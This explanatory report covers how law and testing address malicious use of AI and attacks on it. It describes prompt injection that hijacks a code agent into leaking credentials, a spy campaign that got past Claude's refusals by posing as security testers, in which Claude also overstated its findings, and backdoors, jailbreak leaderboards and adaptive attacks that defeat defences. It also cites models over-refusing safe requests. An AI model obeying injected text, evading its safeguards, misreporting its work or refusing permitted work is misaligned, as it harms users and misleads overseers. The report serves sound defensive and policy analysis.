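# How regulation protects deployed AI systems against malicious use and adversarial attacks

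## Malicious use and attacks on AI systems: the basic terms

Malicious use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to write malicious software or run a fraud. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system behave in ways its provider or rightful user does not want, or to extract its secrets. Governments regulate both, mostly by placing duties on the companies that build and run AI systems. These companies can adopt safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that make misuse or attack harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning the accounts of people who abuse it.

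Malicious use and adversarial attacks differ from accidents because someone intends them. A machine-learning model is a program that learns statistical patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and its output can go wrong without anyone intending it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) divides the causes of such failures into adversarial and non-adversarial ones. Fog that keeps a car's camera from reading a stop sign is a non-adversarial cause. Someone who alters the sign to fool the camera is an adversary, and can keep trying new alterations until one works.

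### Four cases

Malicious use and adversarial attacks overlap, but neither category contains the other. A user who asks an unprotected system for help with a crime and gets it has used the system maliciously without attacking it, because there were no restrictions to get around. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "misuse enablement" among attackers' goals, but defines it as getting around technical restrictions imposed by the system's owner. If a regulator adopted this definition unchanged, it would not cover malicious use of a system without such restrictions.

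More often the system has safeguards, and the user gets past them with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do something its safeguards should have stopped. If the user wants the output for a crime, the jailbreak is an attack and the crime is malicious use. Many jailbreaks harm nobody, since companies pay testers to find them.

A spying operation disclosed in November 2025 is an example of malicious use. The attackers used an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or browsing the web, with little human supervision. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the US company's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.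 It broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weak points to sorting stolen data, while humans chose the targets and approved the main escalations. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got round the training by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The numbers come from Anthropic, which sees only what passes through its own service. Claude often overstated its findings, and some of the login details it reported did not work, so the operators had to check its results by hand. But the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available testing tools and wrote little malware of its own. Anthropic concludes that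 less experienced and less well-funded groups could now attempt the same thing.

An outsider can also hijack someone else's agent through text that the agent reads. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* documents the security firm's demonstration of such an attack on Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Willison (2025) drew attention to it on 25 November 2025 in a blog entry with the same title. In the demonstration, a programmer asks the editor's agent for help with software and points it to a guide on the web. Text hidden in the guide causes the agent to collect login credentials and private code from the programmer's project and send them to an address where the attacker can read them. A default setting that should have kept the agent out of the credentials file failed to do so.

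PromptArmor's test was a demonstration, and no real customer lost data in it. Google had warned users about data leaks when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor gives that warning little weight because Antigravity encourages people to run several agents in the background and its recommended settings let the agent decide when a human should review its work.

In a hijacking, the user is the victim. Hijacking is also malicious use, because the hijacker uses an AI system to do harm. But a hijacker needs no account with the provider, so checks on the provider's customers would not find them. PromptArmor's own test was an adversarial attack without malicious use.

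The last case is a thief who copies the model and removes its safeguards. A model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues call this further training "fine-tuning circumvention". Copying the model and removing its safeguards are both attacks on the provider. What the thief then does with the model may be malicious use, but the provider can't monitor it or stop it by banning an account. The provider of an open-weight model is equally unable to intervene, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights without stealing them.

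### Types of attack

What attackers can do depends on whether they can access a model's inputs, the documents it retrieves, its training data, or its weights. It also depends on how much they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing about how it works internally. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone much of what a white-box attack requires.

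In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input, such as an image, a sound or a document, so that the model produces the wrong output. Specialists call the altered input an adversarial example. In the cases that Vassilev and colleagues cite, vision systems misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs, and autonomous vehicles swerved into the oncoming lane. Evasion matters most for predictive systems, which recognise, sort or score things. These systems still made up the majority of industrial AI applications in early 2025, although chatbots get more attention.

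Jailbreaks and prompt injection both exploit the way language models take instructions. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single run of text, so it can treat hostile text in the material as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets attackers slip commands disguised as ordinary data into a database. In a jailbreak, the user supplies hostile text that gets the model to break the provider's rules. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that the model reads, and these make the model act against its user's interests. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for hostile text that users type in themselves.

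The damage from a prompt injection depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only summarises a document may return a false summary. An agent with access to files, accounts and a web browser can leak or change whatever it can reach, as the Antigravity test showed.

Poisoning happens earlier, while a model is being trained. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. Developers of large models collect text and images from across the internet, so outsiders have many places to plant malicious data, and a relatively small share may be enough. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the model or the training process, for instance by offering other developers a doctored model to build on. Either method can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and the model can seem normal until then. Researchers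 have found backdoors that survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a company that buys a model cannot rely on its own training to remove them.

Extraction attacks use a model's responses to obtain personal or confidential records from its training data, the private instructions that an application's designer has given it, or details of its architecture and weights. A related attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training data, but that can itself reveal sensitive information if the data came from a clinic, for example. Attackers can also steal the weights by conventional hacking of the server where they are stored, which is why AI security and ordinary computer security are hard to separate.

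Some attackers want only to disrupt a system. Vassilev and colleagues use the category "availability" for attacks that slow a system down, increase its computing load or keep other users from getting timely answers.

Some of these terms now appear in legislation. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which covers AI systems in sensitive uses, names data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. It does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection by name.

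### From developer to user

Several companies are usually involved in bringing an AI model from training to its users. For example, one firm trains a general-purpose model, a software company uses it to build a customer-service assistant, and a bank buys the assistant and puts it on its website for customers to use. Each of these parties can prevent some attacks but not others.

The European Union's AI Act has legal terms for most of these roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. The firm that trains the model is therefore a model provider, and the software company that sells the assistant is a system provider. The Act calls a company that integrates a model into a system a "downstream provider",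 even if the company trained the model itself. The bank is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for professional activity.

The Act does not define "customer" or "attacker". Under a literal reading, a state-backed hacking group might count as a deployer, though nobody expects it to meet a deployer's duties, such as following the instructions for use. The Act regulates the companies in the supply chain and leaves those who misuse or attack AI systems mainly to criminal law.

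The Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. It differs from malicious use because it includes careless use by an employee as well as fraud, and it can exclude malicious use that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

A flaw in a widely used model can affect every product built on it, and each product adds its own openings for attack, such as a connection to private files. Google makes both the Antigravity editor and the Gemini model used in the test, so it could in principle have fixed the problem in either one. A start-up that built the same editor on a rented model could change the editor's default settings but could not retrain the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents make this division of labour worse by widening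 the gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

### Laws, standards, codes and guidance

Documents about AI security differ greatly in legal force, which is hard to judge from their titles. A law binds everyone it covers, and authorities can penalise those who break it. But laws on technical subjects tend to be general, and an engineer cannot work out what to build from a phrase like "appropriate level of cybersecurity".

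In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the procedure. The Commission sends a request to the recognised European standards bodies, whose committees of experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text. For the AI Act, the request covers ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats its product as compliant unless an authority proves otherwise. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

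The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary code under the AI Act. The European Commission accepts it as an adequate way for model providers who sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing does not give them a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards confer, but the Code still has considerable practical weight. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little on the malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code sets out extensive measures against it.

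The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary guidance, although the government intends it to feed into a global standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. NIST's catalogue of attacks is also guidance, and it includes an explicit notice that it creates no legal requirement or defence. Such guidance still shapes the law indirectly, because legislators and standards committees often borrow its definitions.

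The AI Act is the broadest binding law in this area. It applies to providers who place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses or regulated products that the Act lists.

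The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current schedule. The first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement of both from 2 August 2026. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, the Commission can therefore enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the Act's security requirements will not apply to makers of hiring tools for another year.

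## Choosing which threats a rule covers and who must guard against them

State legislators in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) object that the label "AI legislation" lumps together deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue systems. They advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then work out who is best placed to prevent it. The parties they say lawmakers could regulate range from chip manufacturers to end users. For malicious use and adversarial attacks, the main candidates are the offender, the deployer, the system provider, the model developer and the website that hosts models for download.

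One common principle puts the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a broader test based on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. BSA, the software industry's trade association, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that duties should match each company's information and position in the supply chain. BSA's members have an interest in narrow duties, but giving a duty to a company that can't carry it out doesn't protect anyone.

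### Who can see and prevent what

| Duty-holder | What it can see | What it can prevent | Cost of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender | Its own intentions and plan | The whole offence | Little for honest users, but police must find and reach the offender |
| Deployer | How its own staff and customers use the system | Needless access to files, accounts and tools | Expertise that small firms often lack |
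| System provider | The product's design and, if it runs the product itself, how people use it | Unsafe default settings, missing filters and missing approval steps | Slower or less convenient products |
| Model developer | Requests from many accounts and products, often without their context | Harmful answers, repeated abuse and theft of the weights | Refusals that also affect legitimate users |
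| Host of downloadable models | Uploaded files and the accounts that publish them | Further downloads from its own site | Screening many uploads, with no way to recall copies |

A legal duty to filter out requests for help with fraud would push careless system providers to add filters, but it would not deter a provider who wants the fraud to succeed. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, gives WormGPT and FraudGPT as examples of AI systems that produce convincing phishing messages. If the maker of such a tool is a criminal, the only companies left to regulate are the developer of the underlying model and the host that distributes it.

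In the espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, each target could see at most the break-in to its own network. Anthropic ran both the model and the programming agent, so it could connect activity across accounts and ban the accounts involved. But the attackers had posed as security testers, and if the model had refused requests strictly enough to stop them, it would also have turned away real testers.

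The system provider matters more in a hijacking like the Antigravity demonstration. A programmer can't reasonably check every web page for hidden instructions, and the provider has no attacker's account to ban. A default setting that reliably kept the agent away from login credentials would have limited the damage with little inconvenience to users. A business that deploys an agent can also give it fewer permissions, if someone has told the business about the danger.

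Only the developer can protect a model's weights before a thief copies them. Afterward, police can pursue the thief and hosts can refuse to distribute the file. A duty on an open-weight developer likewise has to take effect before release.

Some companies fit none of these roles. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the AI Act's fixed categories. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of companies that make the outside tools agents use. These companies are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which relies mainly on contracts between them and the providers of high-risk systems.

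The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways a deployer or other third party can take on a provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, the original provider must help a company that repurposes its system, for instance by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

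### The case for regulating only offenders

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023) argues that regulation should focus on the people who misuse AI. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, points out that AI can help a pathologist find cancer cells as well as help a criminal, and that the intent to do harm comes from the person. It therefore considers it neither feasible nor desirable to limit the use of AI to augment people's abilities, and prefers penalties that rise with the harm done.

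Fraud, cyberattacks and the development of bioweapons were crimes before AI, and according to Real Instituto Elcano, the drafters of the EU's AI Act saw little point in covering them extensively again. Providers of general tools also can't foresee every use, and strict duties may make them overcautious. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a test in which language models refused clearly safe requests because the requests mentioned a sensitive topic.

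Penalties deter only people who expect a court to reach them, and a state-sponsored group working from abroad has little reason to expect that. MITRE concedes that penalties come after the harm and that offenders may remain anonymous, so it also recommends near-real-time monitoring. Punishment also can't undo some harms, such as the release of a pathogen or the spread of an intimate image that thousands of people have copied.

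Scale is another reason to involve companies. A developer's safeguard applies to every request its model receives, possibly from millions of users, while police investigate offences one at a time. Real Instituto Elcano argues that AI makes malicious activity both easier and more tempting, which makes the threat of prosecution a weak deterrent. It gives no crime figures to support this, but the espionage campaign is consistent with it.

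Even a law aimed at offenders needs some help from companies. MITRE wants AI systems to be auditable so that prosecutors can show what someone did with a system and why. Offenders won't keep the records this requires, so a provider or deployer must. The neutrality of tools is a good reason to keep companies' duties modest, but not to eliminate them.

Laws on sexual deepfakes show that legislators can assign responsibility for the same harm differently. As Curl and Rozenshtein describe it, the US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act targets people who share non-consensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove the images when notified. The EU's ban targets the AI systems that generate them. Platforms can remove an image only after someone has published it, whereas a ban on the AI system can prevent the image from being created, provided the system's maker is within reach of EU law.

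### Three ways to bring adversaries into a law

The AI Act addresses adversaries through three legal concepts: attack by an outsider, reasonably foreseeable misuse and systemic risk. Article 15 covers the first, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This wording clearly covers someone who hijacks a system, but less clearly covers a paying customer who jailbreaks it. It does not cover a fraudster who uses an unprotected system as it normally works, because the fraudster exploits no vulnerability.

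Rules can also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. Courts in negligence and product liability cases have long considered what a reasonable company should have anticipated, even if the defendant did not. This standard is harder to apply when several companies contribute to a product. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) lists factors for assigning liability, including whether component suppliers should foresee specific uses, each party's expertise, and when a safety measure can be added most efficiently.

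The EU AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks of any reasonably foreseeable use outside that purpose.

The Act's definition does not settle how precisely a provider must foresee misuse. If a provider has to foresee only the kind of misuse, its duty is broad, but if it has to foresee the method, it could use each new jailbreak as an excuse. Since Anthropic's report of November 2025, no maker of a programming agent can credibly call AI-assisted break-ins unforeseeable, though the particular story an intruder will use to get past the safeguards is much harder to predict.

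Real Instituto Elcano expects some companies to exploit the vagueness. It cites a court case over self-harm in which OpenAI attributed the harm partly to "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. That case did not concern malicious use, but a provider could make the same argument about a crime.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote those uses. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* says the Commission will adopt the final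 version by the end of 2026.

The duty to assess foreseeable misuse covers only high-risk systems, and only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The Act's definition of misuse also excludes a system's intended purpose, so if a seller advertises a chatbot for fraud, using it for fraud does not count as misuse.

Systemic risks are dangers that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, regardless of intended purpose, that significantly affect the EU market or society, and that can spread widely through products built on those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires every provider of these models who follows it to examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. The first three clearly include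 malicious use. However, systemic risk excludes less capable models and harm that ruins one person's life without spreading, such as the blackmail of a former partner.

### Two analyses of the AI Act's coverage

Real Instituto Elcano examined which provisions of the Act address each of nine kinds of malicious use, and which other EU laws might fill the gaps. It drew the nine from the work of AI safety organisations, policy reports, academic research and reported incidents.

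Elcano found that the Act extensively covers only one category of threat, state surveillance and oppression, where it bans social scoring and some uses of biometric identification and predictive policing. It found partial or indirect coverage of disinformation, fake and abusive content, fraud, and cyber offence, and no direct coverage of biological and chemical weapons, deliberately created rogue AI, autonomous weapons, or the concentration of power. The Act excludes military uses because defence is a matter for the member states. It also excludes personal, non-professional use, which Elcano considers an important gap even though policing such use would require mass surveillance.

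Elcano's assessment of abusive content is out of date because it was written before the EU adopted its ban on generators of sexual deepfakes. Elcano also concentrated on the Act's own text, but the Code of Practice names biological and chemical weapons and cyber offence, which makes those gaps smaller for the most capable models. Elcano mainly wanted to know whether other countries could use the Act as a template, and for that purpose the Act's reliance on other EU laws is a weakness. As Elcano acknowledges, this is less of a weakness inside the EU, where those laws also apply.

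Gardhouse and colleagues examined the obligations that the Act places on model providers, system providers and deployers in response to five problems with AI agents, including misuse. For most of the analysis they assumed an agent that counts as high-risk and runs on a model with systemic risk. The strict rules for high-risk systems and those for models with systemic risk both apply to such an agent, so any gap in its coverage is likely to be at least as wide for other agents.

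Researchers found that providers of models with systemic risk have the most specific duties against misuse. These providers must assess and reduce dangers such as cyber offence, and protect their models from theft. System providers have general duties on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management, written with traditional product and security risks in mind. Deployers must take measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, but need not anticipate how someone might hijack or repurpose their agent.

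The emphasis on model providers is partly sensible. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers have far more leverage over misuse than deployers, because providers decide when to release a capability and who gets access to it. Blocking prohibited content once, in the model, is also more reliable than expecting every agent developer to build the same safeguard. But providers often don't know which files and accounts a business will connect to its agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call the result a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge lie with different parties and none of them has a complete view of the risk. Their study interprets legal texts and does not measure how companies behave, so it can't establish how much harm the gap causes.

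### Thresholds for the strictest duties

Regulators rarely impose the same duties on every AI company. They need a threshold, and each common one can miss a dangerous system.

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their type of use. This concentrates duties on sensitive decisions such as hiring and spares many harmless products, but malicious users don't confine themselves to the listed uses. An agent sold only for programming falls outside the high-risk category, yet an agent of this kind did most of the tactical work in the espionage campaign. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an agent can become riskier when somebody gives it new tools or permissions, even if its legal category stays the same.

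The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A US executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that compute thresholds are appealing because they can trigger a risk assessment before training, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. These thresholds also burden few companies, because few can afford training runs of this size.

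*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts these advantages but advises against using training compute alone. Better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power, and the amount used in training does not indicate how many people will use the model or for what. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, and no authority has an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

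Developers can also stay below the EU's threshold for training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to do so, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and using more computing power when the model answers. In one illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations to train into a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try repeatedly, which would put the second model well below the threshold. Ansari gives no measurement for this comparison, but the problem is real because the threshold counts only training. Ansari still considers compute useful for a first screening.

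Thresholds based on a developer's size are easier to check, since revenue appears in company accounts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both focus on large developers. Size is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their systems are. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such laws may miss highly capable agents from smaller organisations. MITRE argued in 2023 against rules aimed only at big technology companies, because open-source development gives smaller companies access to similar tools.

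A threshold meant for general-purpose AI can miss specialised systems. A drug-discovery model that someone could repurpose to design toxins may use little computing power and belong to a small company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, with any one of them enough to bring a system under the rule. Testing for dangerous capabilities would more directly measure what regulators care about, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, though it notes practical problems. Such a threshold works only if evaluators find the capability before a malicious user does.

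## Why ordinary testing does not show that a system resists attack

A regulator who requires a system to resist attack needs a way to tell whether it does. Developers can usually supply plenty of test results, but many come from ordinary testing, in which the developer runs the system on a fixed or random sample of expected inputs and counts the failures. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the article leaves open what role accuracy plays in measuring the other two. A high accuracy score is very weak evidence of security, but a provider might offer one as evidence because the article leaves this open.

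### The average and the worst case

Ordinary testing estimates an average. Let D be the distribution of expected inputs, meaning all the inputs users might send together with how often they send each one. Let F(x) equal 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it doesn't. The average failure rate p is then

p = E[F(x)], with x drawn from D

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all inputs weighted by how common they are. Nobody can run every input, so a tester draws n of them at random and divides the number of failures by n.

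An attacker doesn't draw inputs from D. Attackers follow a strategy s, a plan for choosing inputs that can take the system's earlier answers into account. Let B be the attacker budget: the time, attempts, skill, money and access available. Let S(B) be the set of all strategies possible within that budget. The attacker's best chance of success, W, is

W(B) = max Pr(s succeeds), over all s in S(B)

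where Pr means probability and max picks the highest value among all those strategies. A strategy succeeds if it produces at least one failure of the kind the attacker wants.

p and W can differ greatly. If a model has a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, a random sample will almost never include the phrase, so p is close to zero. But W is 1 for an attacker who knows the phrase, even with a budget of one attempt.

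An attacker can imitate ordinary users and send random inputs from D until something fails, so W is at least as high as the success rate of this crude method. The average failure rate therefore gives a lower bound on an attacker's chances of success, but not an upper bound.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both average and worst-case measurements. To estimate the average, OpenAI had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write new replies in real conversations between users and the previous model. It forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. For the worst case, OpenAI used attacks from its own red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. It reported how the model's score changed with the attacker's budget. OpenAI ran this second test without the filters that protect the public version, so it measured only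 one layer of defence.

### What a thousand clean tests leave open

A tester who runs 1,000 random prompts and sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent. This limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show it.

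Attackers can try many times. If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The table applies the two formulas to tests of different sizes, assuming the highest failure rate consistent with finding no failures in each test.

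| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

These percentages are calculated as if every attempt had the same chance of success and no attempt affected another. Neither is realistic. A model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, so a thousand repetitions may be little more likely to succeed than one. The provider may also ban the account after twenty refusals. The formula overstates the danger in both cases, but it understates the danger if the attacker learns from each refusal, or if one person finds a working jailbreak and posts it for thousands of others to use.

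The main problem is that the 0.3 percent applies only to prompts drawn the way the tester drew them, and a bigger sample doesn't solve that.

### Attackers choose their inputs

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the American non-profit FAR.AI measured how much difference the choice of inputs makes. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same blocks. In July 2026 the team ran all 1,500 against four leading models, using harmful requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests about any one kind.

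Of the 1,000 random attacks, 6.3 percent were universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 1.8 percent were on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 attacks, 77 percent were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 46 percent were on Gemini. The expert's choices raised that share about twelvefold on Grok and twenty-six-fold on Gemini, although the models and building blocks were the same. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone with a single target could probably do better.

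The random attacks worked best in largely the same areas as the expert's attacks, so random testing found the weak points but greatly underestimated how weak they were.

Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 percent of random combinations might still work on them. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, some 300,000 working jailbreaks could exist even though the test found none. The program that graded the answers also missed a third of the biological responses that human experts had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues argue that such errors don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right given the large gap between them.

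FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000, but adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". The estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and does not adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for a later version of its test.

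### Why a clean result proves so little

Testers can prove that a system has a weakness by finding one attack that works and that others can reproduce, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that no experiment can prove a defence robust. The most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A regulator therefore can't interpret a clean result without knowing how much effort and what resources the testers put into their attacks.

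For example, OpenAI devoted more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI found none in 1,500 attacks. But according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Before release, OpenAI blocked the specific attacks it had learned of. FAR.AI tested the model only after that, which may explain part of the difference. The Institute still expected more red-teaming to find similar attacks.

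In September 2026, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledging that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The note is about tests of whether the model behaves as OpenAI intends, but the limitation applies equally to tests of resistance to attack.

Attacks that appear to succeed also need checking. Testers often use another AI model to decide whether an answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues found that such graders can be fooled, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

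### Defences that only stop old attacks

Developers often test a defence against a published list of attack prompts. Those prompts worked on earlier models, and the developer may have designed or trained the defence with the same or similar prompts. A good score then shows that the defence stops attacks its designers already knew about, but not that it would stop an adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

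Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Some defences added protective instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some used a separate filter to screen inputs or outputs, and some relied on checks meant to be hidden from attackers. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned existing general attack methods to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power, and the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the defences.

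A standard set of fixed prompt injections succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against two defences based on added instructions, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time. Secrecy helped only a little. One defence with a hidden check failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95 percent of the time against one who knew exactly how it worked.

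The researchers also held a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but a regulator who accepted only automated tests would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

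These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. In the filter tests, for example, the attack program had access to the filter's confidence scores, which a real attacker often doesn't. The researchers tested whether anyone could break each defence and did not look for the attack that needed the fewest resources. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

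Research on image recognition went through the same cycle earlier. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a 2020 study that re-tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks. In all but one case, the models were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. One reason is gradient masking. Many attack programs measure how small changes to an input affect the output. Some defences distort this measurement without removing the underlying weakness, so the attack fails and the defence looks strong until someone tries a method that doesn't need the measurement. Results also depend on the type of attack. When Talluri tested leading image models against several types of alteration, the worst result was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

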